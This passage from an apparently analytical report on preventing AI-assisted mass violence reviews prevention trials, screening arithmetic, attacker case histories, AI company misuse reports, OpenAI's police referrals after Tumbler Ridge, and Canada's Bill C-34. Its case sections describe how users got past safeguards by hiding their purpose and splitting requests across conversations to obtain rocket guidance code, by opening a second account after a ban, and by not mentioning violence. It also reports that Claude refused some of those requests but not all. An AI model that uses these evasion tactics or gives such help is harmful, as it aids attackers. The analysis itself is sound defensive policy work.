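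If problem-solving therapy does reduce suicide by 55%, doctors would have to treat about 410 patients to prevent one death in a year. A single trial would need about 21,000 patients, nearly as many as all 60 trials combined, to have an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of the suicide rate.

Most researchers therefore measure repeat self-harm rather than suicide. Cochrane's *Psychosocial interventions for adults who self-harm* (2021) covers 76 trials with 21,414 participants and treats suicide as a secondary outcome. The most promising treatment was individual cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and question their automatic thoughts. At the end of treatment, the odds ratio for repeat self-harm was 0.35, but this result came from only 238 people and could be due to chance (confidence interval 0.12–1.02). The evidence was somewhat better at 6 and 12 months,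 but still of low certainty. *Psychosocial interventions for self-harm and suicide prevention in liaison psychiatry*, Quinlivan's overview of earlier reviews, also links CBT to less repeat self-harm, particularly with longer follow-up.

Cochrane found no clear benefit from postcards, phone calls and other remote contact in preventing repeat self-harm, although these are among the methods that Roncete and colleagues associate with fewer suicides. Both findings could be true because they concern different outcomes. A health service that judged brief contact only by repeat self-harm might therefore abandon something that saves lives.

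In *Adult life outcomes for adolescents 12.4 years after dialectical behavior therapy*, Mehlum, Dibaj and colleagues (2026) traced 61 of the 77 young people from a trial of another talking therapy. They could compare self-harm and suicidal thoughts more than a decade later, but a trial with 77 participants is too small to show whether a treatment prevents suicide, however long the follow-up.

### A school programme and cash transfers

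The SEYLE trial tested prevention among ordinary pupils, most about 15 years old, rather than patients who had come to a doctor. Researchers randomly assigned 168 schools in ten European Union countries, with 11,110 pupils, to a control group or one of three programmes. One trained teachers to recognise pupils at risk, another had professionals screen pupils and refer those who needed help, and the third, Youth Aware of Mental Health, gave every pupil about five hours of lessons and role-play.

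*School-based suicide prevention programmes* (Wasserman, Hoven and colleagues, 2015) reports that lessons for pupils reduced suicide attempts and severe suicidal thoughts, while teacher training and screening had no significant effect on either. After 12 months, 0.70% of the pupils who received the lessons had attempted suicide for the first time during the study, compared with 1.51% of the control group. Severe suicidal thoughts had newly appeared in 0.75% of those taught, compared with 1.37% of the control group.

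This is good evidence for a universal programme, but only 14 pupils in one group and 34 in the other had attempted suicide, so a few wrong answers to the questionnaire could noticeably change the result. Nobody in the trial died by suicide. At the general population's rate of about 12 per 100,000 a year, a trial would need nearly 800,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a halving of deaths. The National Elf Service's appraisal of the trial, *Suicide prevention in schools*, noted that others still had to replicate the result and show that the programme was good value.

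*Income Shocks and Suicides* (Christian, Hensel and Roth, 2019), a study from Indonesia, did measure deaths. The government introduced a programme in different areas at different times that gave money to poor households with children or a pregnant woman. The researchers compared changes in suicide rates between areas with the programme and areas still without it. The payments reduced suicide by 0.36 per 100,000 people a year, or 18%, and a randomised experiment within the programme supported this result. Suicide rates also varied with the success of harvests, which makes it more plausible that income was the cause.

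The 18% fall in total suicides in Indonesia is comparable to the falls that followed pesticide bans in South Korea and Sri Lanka. The Indonesian figure covers every method, so switching between methods cannot have cancelled the benefit. But Indonesia's recorded suicide rate was only about 2 per 100,000, which suggests that many deaths went unrecorded. At that rate, the fall amounts to one fewer death a year for every 280,000 people. *The role of cash transfers in preventing suicides in LMICs* (2020), a policy brief, describes a similar result in Brazil and calls the effects large and long-lasting.

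| Programme | People studied | Follow-up | Deaths measured? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving therapy after self-harm | Part of a review of 22,654 patients | 6–12 months | Yes | 55% fewer suicides, from few trials |
| Brief contact after self-harm | Part of the same review | Over 12 months | Yes | 66% fewer suicides, from few trials |
| CBT after self-harm | 238 adults | End of treatment | Not as the main outcome | Less repeat self-harm, could be chance |
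| School lessons | Part of a trial of 11,110 pupils | 12 months | None occurred | About half as many attempts |
| Cash transfers | Population of Indonesia | Several years | Yes | 18% fewer suicides |

Poverty and despair are plausible causes of suicide, and the cash transfers show that relieving poverty can save lives. Both are much less plausible as causes of an attempt to kill thousands of strangers, so trials of violence prevention are more relevant to AI misuse.

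### Becoming a Man

Becoming a Man is a programme for teenage boys in Chicago schools. Groups of about eight meet for an hour a week during the school day and use methods from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). In the first exercise, a boy has 30 seconds to get a ball that his partner is holding. Almost everyone uses force, and the group leader then points out that nobody asked for the ball.

*Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2015) reports two randomised trials, one with 2,740 young people over one school year and another with 2,064 over two. Taking part reduced arrests for violent crime by 45–50% during the programme. In the first trial, the only one with later data, the effect on arrests did not last, but high school graduation rose by 12–19%. The estimated benefits were at least five times the cost.

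As researchers tested the programme in more schools, the results became less impressive. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Preventing Youth Violence* (2018) pools four trials with 9,804 pupils. Arrests for violent crime fell by 19% to 37%, depending on when researchers measured them, and only the 37% fall was statistically significant. Two trials had clearly good results, one had mixed results, and in the other, participants did no better than the control group and perhaps worse. Differences between the pupils did not seem to explain this, and the evaluators had not found another explanation.

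They still think the programme is probably worthwhile, with benefits between two and ten times its cost, though those ratios could be due to chance. Based on the first two trials alone, one would have expected about twice the effect.

The programme may not change motives much. In the second trial, researchers led some of the boys to believe that a classmate had treated them unfairly in a game. Those who had been through Becoming a Man took 80% longer to decide how to respond, but then retaliated about as much as the others. Heller and colleagues think the programme works because it teaches boys to stop and consider whether a situation calls for aggression. That could prevent a fight in a corridor, but someone who has planned an attack for months has already had time to think.

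The same paper describes a trial in Chicago's juvenile detention centre, where similar sessions formed part of a larger set of reforms. Among 2,693 admissions, followed for at least 18 months, the reforms reduced returns to the centre by 21%. The reforms also included better-educated staff and rewards for good behaviour, so the trial cannot show how much of the reduction came from the sessions.

### Therapy and cash in Liberia

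A trial in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, mainly tested whether such effects can last. It recruited 999 men involved in crime and violence, whose average age was 25. Researchers randomly offered them eight weeks of CBT-based group therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. Most of the therapy group leaders had been criminals or members of armed groups.

Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan (2017) report in *Reducing Crime and Violence* that therapy alone reduced crime and violence at first, but the effect faded. Therapy followed by cash still had a substantial effect after a year. The cash had stopped raising incomes by then, so they suggest it had given the men more time to practise what they had learned.

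In *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years*, Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2023) interviewed 833 of the men again. The results contradicted nearly all of the 30 researchers who made forecasts, who had expected the remaining effect to shrink and therapy alone to do nothing after ten years. The table shows the fall in an index of antisocial behaviour, which covers stealing, drug selling, fighting and similar acts. The fall is given in standard deviations, a measure of how much the men differed from one another.

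| Group | After one month | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy only | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.20 (p = 0.059) |
| Therapy and cash | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 (p = 0.019) |
| Cash only | 0.08 | Rose by 0.13 | 0.08 (p = 0.48) |

The result for therapy and cash is the best evidence so far that a short programme can reduce violent and criminal behaviour for many years. The result for therapy alone is harder to interpret because the effect nearly disappeared and then returned. The effect may have been moderate and steady, with one of the surveys measuring it badly, but the result may also be partly chance.

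The men reported all of these outcomes themselves. At the one-year survey, local researchers spent several days with 240 of the men to check their answers about theft, gambling, drug use and homelessness. They found no sign that men who had received therapy lied more than the others, but nobody repeated the check after ten years. Deaths among the men, which do not depend on their honesty, did not fall in any group. But the men's own deaths, many of them from illness, are a poor measure of how much violence they committed.

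Without a control group in this trial, even a useless programme would have appeared to prevent about two thirds of thefts and robberies. Men in the control group received no programme, but their thefts and robberies still fell from 5.7 per man every two weeks to 1.8 after a year, probably because recruiters had met many of them at an unusually bad time in their lives.

### READI and the men most likely to be shot

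Chicago's READI programme, a much more intensive approach for adults, offered men 18 months of paid work along with group CBT. Staff found them through an algorithm that used police records, through outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods, and among people leaving prison or jail. Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, randomly assigned 2,456 men to receive an offer or not, and 55% of those who received one started the programme.

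After 20 months, the main outcome, an index of serious violence, had not changed significantly. Arrests for shootings and homicides, one of the index's three parts, fell by 65% among participants. With three parts tested, that fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13 after adjustment). In an earlier version of the paper, arrests for other serious violent crimes rose by 13%, though that figure was also very uncertain.

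*Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* (Grewal, Kang and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the main outcome did not change, but credits the programme with the 65% fall without mentioning the adjustment. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI)*, by Arnold Ventures, one of the programme's funders, emphasises that the programme had no significant effect on violence overall.

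The men whom outreach workers referred did much better. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%, and they were 43% less likely to be victims. Bhatt and colleagues had planned to examine this group separately, and the results remained significant after adjustment. But outreach workers often looked for men who seemed ready to change, and passed over some who were still intent on revenge. A programme for potential mass killers would have to reach the kind of people those workers passed over.

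| Programme | People studied | Follow-up | Effect on violence | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming a Man, first two trials | 4,804 | During the programme | Violent-crime arrests down 45–50% | Under $2,000 |
| Becoming a Man, all four trials | 9,804 | One or two years | Violent-crime arrests down 19–37%, partly uncertain | $1,100–$1,850 a year |
| Liberia, therapy and cash | 999 in all groups | Ten years | Antisocial behaviour down 0.25 standard deviations | $530 |
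| READI | 2,456 | 20 months | No significant change in the main outcome | About $46,000 |

### Programmes against violent extremism

Programmes for people drawn to extremist violence are the closest match to the AI problem, but they have the weakest evidence. The Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programmes, has examined three kinds, including case management and partnerships between police and other agencies. In *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence and related forms of violence*, Lewis and colleagues (2024) found no study rigorous enough to show whether giving each person an individual plan and a case worker prevents violence. Mazerolle and colleagues (2021) found that evaluations of police partnerships were too few and too varied to settle whether the partnerships work.

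Counter-narratives, messages designed to make extremist propaganda less persuasive, are easier to test because a researcher can show one to a volunteer and ask questions afterwards. *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy et al., 2020) found that they slightly reduced some risk factors, such as hostility towards other groups, but found no clear reduction in people's intention to act violently. Most of the volunteers were not extremists.

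Violence is so rare, even among people in these programmes, that a trial large enough to measure it is hardly possible. If one in 1,000 participants would otherwise carry out an attack within five years, a trial would need about 94,000 people to have a good chance of detecting that a programme halved that rate. Officials may also be reluctant to leave a potentially dangerous person in a control group, and much of the relevant information is secret. Evaluators therefore measure attitudes, attendance or how well agencies cooperate.

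Some programmes report that few of their participants went on to commit violence, but this is weak evidence that the programmes work. If only one in 1,000 participants would have committed violence anyway, a programme that did nothing would have a success rate of 99.9%. It is also a mistake to call a programme a failure because a participant later carried out an attack, since nobody can count the people who would have attacked without it.

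### Finding 10 attackers among 10 million people

Many of these programmes depend on finding the right people first. In the earlier example of 10 attackers among 10 million chatbot users, a test that is right 99% of the time finds nearly all of the attackers but also flags about 100,000 other people, so only one in 10,000 flagged people is an attacker. For half of the flagged people to be attackers, the test would have to clear 99.9999% of everyone else. No one could confirm that the test identifies 99% of attackers, because there have been too few attackers to test it on.

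READI had a much easier task because shootings in Chicago are concentrated in a small group. Without the programme, every 100 of the men would have suffered about 11 shootings or homicides within 20 months. Bhatt and colleagues calculate that the 2,456 men, roughly 0.1% of the city's population, would have accounted for about 6% of its shooting and homicide victims. About one in 30 of the men would have been arrested for a shooting or homicide, over 300 times the share of attackers among the people flagged in the AI example.

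An AI company could make a positive result more reliable by testing only users who had already done something suspicious. If one in 1,000 people who asked how to make a virus more contagious were a future attacker, about 9% of the people the same test flagged would be future attackers. But the company would miss attackers who never asked its model that question, including those who used a model that nobody monitors.

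The alternative is to offer a programme to everyone, as the SEYLE trial did within its schools. This avoids labelling anyone, but it costs much more. Suppose a programme costs the same as Becoming a Man, $1,850 per person, and persuades 30% of future attackers not to attack. That success rate is optimistic, since nobody has shown that any programme works on such people.

| | Screened programme | Universal programme |
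|---|---|---|
| People treated | About 100,000 | 10 million |
| Total cost | $185 million | $18.5 billion |
| Attackers stopped | 3 | 3 |
| Cost per attacker stopped | $62 million | $6.2 billion |

These figures leave out the cost of the test itself. Even so, $62 million would be a small price for preventing an attack that could kill thousands of people. But if screening led just three of the 100,000 innocent people to become attackers, perhaps because the police began to treat them as suspects, that would cancel the entire benefit.

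The universal programme would match the screened one's total cost if its price fell to $18.50 per person. A few hours of lessons might cost close to that, but a year of weekly meetings would cost more. The universal programme could also be worth funding for its other benefits. Becoming a Man may cover its costs just by reducing ordinary crime and raising graduation rates, and if so, any effect on mass violence would require no extra spending.

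### What common violence reveals about rare attackers

A programme that reduces fights and robberies might also reduce the number of people who want to kill on a large scale, depending on how those people differ from everyone else.

Hostility may vary continuously, like height, with mass killers at the far end of the same bell curve as people who get into fights. If so, a small change across the whole population could have a large effect at the extreme. Suppose that the most hostile one person in a million becomes an attacker, and that a programme makes everyone less hostile by 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the therapy effect in Liberia. The number of people above the original threshold would fall by 64%. If the threshold were instead set at the most hostile tenth of the population, the number above it would fall by only 31%.

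The other possibility is that mass killers are a separate group, with ideologies, delusions or grievances that a lesson about self-control does not change. Then a programme could halve ordinary violence without preventing any mass killings. No trial has included enough future mass killers to show which possibility is right, and mass killers may well include people of both kinds.

The trials give some reason for hope that even people with long records of violence can be helped, because the effects were often largest among those at highest risk. In Liberia, therapy with cash reduced antisocial behaviour by 1.25 standard deviations in the most antisocial quarter of the men and had almost no effect on the rest. Among men referred to READI by outreach workers, the benefits also seemed concentrated in those with a higher predicted risk, although that analysis was exploratory.

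But much of those men's violence arose from street disputes, robbery or drug selling, and a programme can offer someone involved in these a better way to earn money or handle an insult. An attacker with a political or personal mission may want neither. The Liberian men who received therapy and cash became more patient and better at planning ahead, skills that help someone trying to leave crime but could also make someone preparing an attack more dangerous.

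### Costs and delays

The cost of preventing harm varied even more than the cost per person. Blattman and colleagues estimate that a man in Liberia who received both therapy and cash committed 200 fewer thefts and robberies over ten years, in which case each one would have cost about $2.65 to prevent. That estimate assumes that the effect held steady during a nine-year gap between surveys. If READI's apparent effect on arrests for shootings and homicides is real, each arrest avoided cost about $2.1 million. The programme's benefits could still exceed its cost, because police make an arrest in only a minority of shootings and each shooting does enormous damage. Bhatt and colleagues estimate the benefits at 4 to 18 times the cost.

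Some effects appeared quickly. Crime fell within a month of the therapy in Liberia, and arrests fell during the first year of Becoming a Man. The SEYLE lessons had a significant effect after 12 months but not after three. Programmes aimed at children long before they might become violent would take much longer to affect the number of adult attackers.

Finding out whether a programme works takes even longer. Chicago's murder rate jumped in 2016, READI opened in August 2017, and its results appeared in January 2023. AI capabilities can spread faster than that, as they did after GPT-3. A government could start a programme for potential attackers within a year, as Chicago did for gun violence, but it would probably have to expand the programme before knowing whether it worked.

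## Case histories of attackers and suspected misusers

Trials include too few future mass killers to study, so the evidence about them comes from individual cases. Investigators can often establish how long an attacker planned, what limited the damage, whether the attacker tried a substitute and whether anyone recognised the danger in time. A handful of cases is too few to estimate r or k, but it can show which kinds of attacker each strategy might stop.

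### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, including science graduates, and far more money than most terrorist groups. It began working on biological weapons in 1990, after its candidates did badly in a national election. Over the next few years its members repeatedly released what they hoped were deadly agents in and around Tokyo, without causing any known illness.

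*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with imprisoned members to explain why the cult failed. The cult valued loyalty over skill, its secrecy cut it off from outside experts, and its scientists struggled to put what they had read into practice. No law had stopped the cult. Expert advice on demand might have corrected some of its mistakes, which is one reason to worry about AI assistance for groups like this.

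Aum turned increasingly to chemical weapons. Its nerve agent attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about 20 people and injured thousands. In the formula for total deaths, r was 1 because the whole group switched, but h was probably well below 1 because a working biological weapon could have killed far more people.

The authorities had warnings before the subway attack. Cult members had murdered a lawyer who opposed them, along with his family, in 1989, though police did not solve the case until 1995. By the end of 1994 police had found suspicious chemical traces near one of the cult's compounds, and they planned a large raid for March 1995. The cult's leader learned of the plan and ordered the attack to disrupt the raid. Police pressure seems to have hastened the attack, but it also forced the cult to use a weaker batch of sarin, made in a hurry.

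### The 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory for about two decades. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from, so some doubt remains.

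If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, restrictions on outsiders would not have stopped him. He already had the training, equipment and permission to work with the bacterium, and would not have needed a chatbot. He may have planned the mailings quickly, since the first letters went out a week after the attacks of 11 September.

Bruce Ivins's state of mind was easier to discover than any plan of attack. In 2000 he told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later reviewed his medical records and concluded that the Army could have learned enough before 2001 to keep him out of the laboratory. The panel had the benefit of hindsight, which makes warning signs look clearer, but the case still fits Bostrom's exception for technologies that few people can use.

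### How long lone attackers plan and whom they tell

The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters in the United States* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) covers 63 people who carried out public shootings. Of those whose planning time investigators could establish, 77% had planned for at least a week. A week is long enough to wait out most gun waiting periods, and much longer than the ten minutes of planning that some survivors of suicide attempts report.

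Long planning gives attackers time to find substitutes, but also gives other people time to notice. In the FBI study, 56% of the shooters had revealed their intentions to someone. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 lone terrorists in the United States and Europe and found that 64% had told family or friends that they intended to engage in terrorism-related activity.

When attackers tell someone about their violent thoughts, it rarely helps unless that person acts. Someone who noticed worrying behaviour had told the police in only 41% of the FBI's cases. Friends and relatives may not want to get someone into trouble, and most people who talk about violence never commit any. People now also confide such thoughts to chatbots, and the companies that run them can read what they write.

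### The Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombings

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented truck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and guns while preparing, and the local sheriff called it the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using the chatbot to help build a device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available online and had warned him against illegal activity.

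Livelsberger had rented the truck only four days earlier. According to police, his notes suggested that he had first considered a tourist site in Arizona, but no restriction seems to have made him change targets. Because he had military training, ChatGPT probably contributed little. If it had refused to help, he would probably have used a search engine.

In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, who believed that people should not be born without their consent, died when he set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion injured four others. Court documents cite records from an AI chat application in which he asked about making powerful explosions. They also allege more important help from Daniel Park, who shared Bartkus's beliefs. Prosecutors accused Park of supplying large quantities of chemicals and joining experiments in Bartkus's garage more than three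 months before the attack. Park died in custody before trial.

In both cases investigators showed that the attacker had consulted an AI system, but not that the attack would have failed or done less damage without it. The Palm Springs bomb depended heavily on the chemicals. An American rule requiring sellers to report suspicious purchases, like the European Union's, might have exposed the plan whether or not Bartkus used a chatbot.

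### The Southport attacker and Prevent

On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, murdered three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, England, and seriously injured eight other children and two adults. Unlike most attackers, he had been referred to Prevent, the British government's scheme for identifying people at risk of becoming terrorists and trying to change them. Police officers assess each referral and can send it to a Channel panel, where local agencies decide what help to offer, such as mentoring.

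Schools referred the Southport attacker to Prevent three times, and police closed the case each time before it reached a panel, according to The Political Quarterly. The Southport Inquiry (2026), led by the retired judge Adrian Fulford, concluded that all three referrals should have gone further, given what the police ought to have known. The regional counter-terrorism force, CTPNW (2025), accepted in its submission that it had missed opportunities.

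Prevent was designed to counter terrorism, and his fascination with violence was not tied to a clear ideology. The inquiry found that the danger he posed to others fell between the remits of Prevent, child protection and family support. Each agency tended to treat a referral to another as the end of its own responsibility, and the inquiry called this its most important finding. Agencies also lost information as they passed the case between them. Records from October 2019, nearly five years before the murders, showed a high risk that he would hurt someone.

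Restrictions on means failed too. V2 Radio's *Axel Rudakubana's parents could have prevented Southport attack, inquiry finds* reports that Rudakubana bought three machetes and the ingredients for a poison online. He also tried to buy archery weapons. He never used the poison and killed with a knife, so blocking any one of these purchases would have left him with alternatives. In March 2022 police found him carrying a knife on a bus but did not arrest him. Fulford concluded that officers who understood his history would have arrested him and then found the poison ingredients and a terrorist manual.

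Prevent failed to give him its help, so the case provides no evidence on whether that help works. Few people referred to Prevent receive it. The Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent* (2026) reports totals since 2015 of more than 66,000 referrals, 12,850 cases that reached a panel and 5,700 people who agreed to take part, or about 9% of referrals. Because Prevent depends on consent, the outcome might have been the same even if his case had reached a panel.

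Accepting far more referrals would also bring in thousands of people who were never going to hurt anyone. The inquiry's second phase, due to report in spring 2027, will consider a single agency for children who pose a serious risk to others, according to Local Government Lawyer. Such an agency would address the question of who is responsible for these children, but it would not make violence easier to predict.

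### Anthropic's five biology cases

There is no public record of anyone using an AI chatbot to carry out a biological attack. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes five cases in which scientists used the company's model Claude for work that could support biological weapons but could also have peaceful uses.

| Research | How much Claude helped | Evidence about intent |
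|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Filters blocked the original requests; Claude later edited research documents | The work could make the virus more dangerous or help develop vaccines; planned at a military institute |
| Bird flu | Limited help over several weeks, from weaker models only | Credible research institution; the user concealed their identity and location |
| Poxviruses | Drafted a full grant application in about an hour | The project focused on weakening a virus, but its findings could also help someone do the reverse |
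| Venoms | Largely unrestricted | The stated aim was new medicines; part of a state-supported programme |
| Toxins | Largely unrestricted | Mostly medical aims, but the user asked Claude to keep progress reports vague |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries partly for that reason. All five had evaded its ban on use in their countries, but this is weak evidence of bad intent because scientists there have to get around the ban to use Claude for anything. In a separate search of 30 days of use linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

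Some responses claimed more than this evidence supports. The headline of the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* fits only part of the report, since Claude helped with much of the work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* finds clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. The report as a whole supports this, but the five biology cases show only that scientists wanted help with potentially dangerous research.

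Anthropic argues that open expressions of malice usually come from unsophisticated users, while a capable attacker would present the work as ordinary science. Even the scientists doing the work may not know its purpose. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme believed their work was basic or defensive, because only an inner circle knew the truth. Trying to reduce hostility among such scientists would achieve little, since the hostile intent belonged to the government that employed them.

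Anthropic concludes that filters cannot separate good from bad uses of advanced biology, and that it should offer the most powerful capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. These checks would deal with outsiders who pretend to be scientists, but would do less about real scientists who work for a hostile state, or about an insider like Ivins, who would probably pass.

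The intent was much clearer in another case from the same report, in which a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid its purpose and divided the work among many conversations. Claude refused many of the requests but not all of them. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude, so the ban did not take away everything it had gained.

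### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's automated systems flag conversations, and staff decide whether the user has broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. In June 2025 this process identified an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic.

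About a dozen OpenAI employees had reviewed the account, and some wanted to call the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the law firm Edelson's summary of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. Two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not seen the credible and imminent planning that the company's policy required. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the account under the new criteria.

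The ban was meant to restrict means, but it failed. After police released Van Rootselaar's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Even a perfect ban might not have prevented the shooting, as there is no public evidence that she needed ChatGPT's help to carry it out. The banned account was more useful as a warning, eight months before the shooting, than as a tool to take away from her, though nobody can know whether a police visit would have changed what happened.

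In March 2026 a 25-year-old Florida man began telling ChatGPT about a recent break-up, and later described detailed plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office, which found that he had been harassing her and arrested him. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press coverage.

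*챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that the man had told ChatGPT he owned several guns, and that his lawyer later said he owned none. He might never have attacked the woman, but the police confirmed the harassment by speaking to her before they arrested him. He had also written that he would kill her by the end of the month. If that message dates from March, his deadline had passed weeks before the police acted.

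OpenAI made more than 200 reports to police between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it reported at most about one in a million. Readers cannot tell from the figure how many of those people were dangerous, or how many dangerous users the company missed. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages. OpenAI plans to publish regular safety reports from early 2027.

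Practice at other companies is less clear. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) describes two cases within six weeks in which Anthropic reported a user to the police, and says the company has published no threshold for doing so.

Companies can also use signs of violent intent to decide what a chatbot will answer. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be more cautious with information that someone could misuse when a user's recent conversations contained warning signs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Most people asking the same questions would still get full answers, so the Targetedness Ratio should be higher than for a general ban. A careful attacker could avoid the restriction by not mentioning violence.

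### Rules on telling the police

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) describes its provisions on police reports as a direct response to Tumbler Ridge. The bill, as published by the Parliament of Canada, would make chatbot companies disclose their criteria for reporting users, if they have any, and how many reports they make, but it does not itself require them to report anyone. It also allows for later regulations on how to handle users who express violent intentions, which could require more.

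The bill would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation at once if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt themselves or someone else, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. This is a rare example of intent reduction in AI law. The referral might help someone in a sudden crisis, but a person who has planned for months can ignore it.

Companies that broke the law could face fines of up to 5% of their worldwide revenue or C$20 million, whichever is greater, according to *Bill C-34* (2026), a summary by the law firm Torys. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that a House of Commons committee was still studying the bill in early December.

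Critics object that such rules threaten privacy. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in the *Epoch Times*, argues that a company can find the few conversations covered by the bill only by scanning a vast number of lawful ones, and that it would tell the police too much for fear of fines. OpenAI already scans conversations by choice, but the bill would legally require every large service to do so. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, warns against simply making companies monitor and report private conversations, and would rather regulate how they design their products. The Department of Justice Canada's own review, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill could affect.

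The other main objection is false alarms, which would be as much of a problem here as in screening. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor, said in a Canadian Press story carried by paNOW that the police could not handle reports of every possible suspicion. The government dropped a proposal for mandatory reporting in 2021 after strong opposition. But in the same story, as carried by 620 CKRM, Laidlaw supported a narrow duty to report serious concerns even when an attack did not seem imminent, which would probably have covered Van Rootselaar.

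False alarms can waste police time and harm innocent people, who may lose a job or face armed officers at the door. People who fear being reported may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, so they would miss any offer of help and the company would lose its chance to notice them. Reports therefore work best when the police can check them with little effort, as they did in Florida.

### How selection bias distorts the cases

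Inquiries investigate attacks that happened. Suppose that 20 people were planning attacks, a prevention programme changed the minds of 15, police stopped 3 and the other 2 each killed someone. An inquiry into those two attacks would find that the programme had failed both times, although it had worked for three quarters of the group. Cases like Southport therefore make intent reduction look worse than it is. They also make means restriction look worse than it is, because nobody writes a case history of someone who gave up after a shop refused to sell them a weapon.

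The same bias affects the figures on how many attackers tell someone about their plans. If 72 of every 100 people planning a shooting told someone, and police stopped half of those 72, then 36 of the remaining 64 attackers would have told someone. That is 56%, the FBI's figure, compared with 72% of all planners.

Cases from AI companies have a different bias, because they include only people the company caught on its own service. They leave out anyone who used a downloaded model or hid their purpose well. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Company cases prove that certain kinds of misuse have happened, but nobody can use them to estimate how many attackers exist or what share of them safeguards stop.

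### Which strategy can reach each type of attacker

The table combines these cases with the earlier evidence on suicide, guns and terrorism. Its entries are judgements about which strategy has a realistic chance of working, not measured effects.

| Type of attacker | Example | Restricting means | Reducing intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive individual | Someone in a sudden rage or crisis | Strong: even a short delay may be enough | Crisis help can work, but only if it arrives within hours |
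| Planner acting alone | Southport, Tumbler Ridge, Palm Springs | Useful if the substitute is much weaker; AI limits matter most for people without skills | Possible over months or years, if someone notices and takes responsibility |
| Organised group | Aum Shinrikyo | Slows the group and may push it to a less deadly weapon | Some members may leave or inform on the others; leaders are hard to reach |
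| Insider | The anthrax letters, if the FBI was right | Limits on outsiders do nothing; controls inside the laboratory can help | Screening and support are practical because the workforce is small |
| State | The Soviet biological weapons programme | Chatbot filters do little, since a state can train its own experts and may build its own models | Treaties and deterrence can influence governments; programmes for individuals cannot |

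## Controlled tests of AI assistance and AI safeguards

In both the Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombings, investigators could show that the attacker had consulted an AI system but not that it had made a difference. Controlled trials can measure that difference by comparing people who attempt a task with AI to people who attempt it without. Other tests measure how much of AI's help safeguards remove and how many legitimate users they turn away.

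### How an uplift trial works

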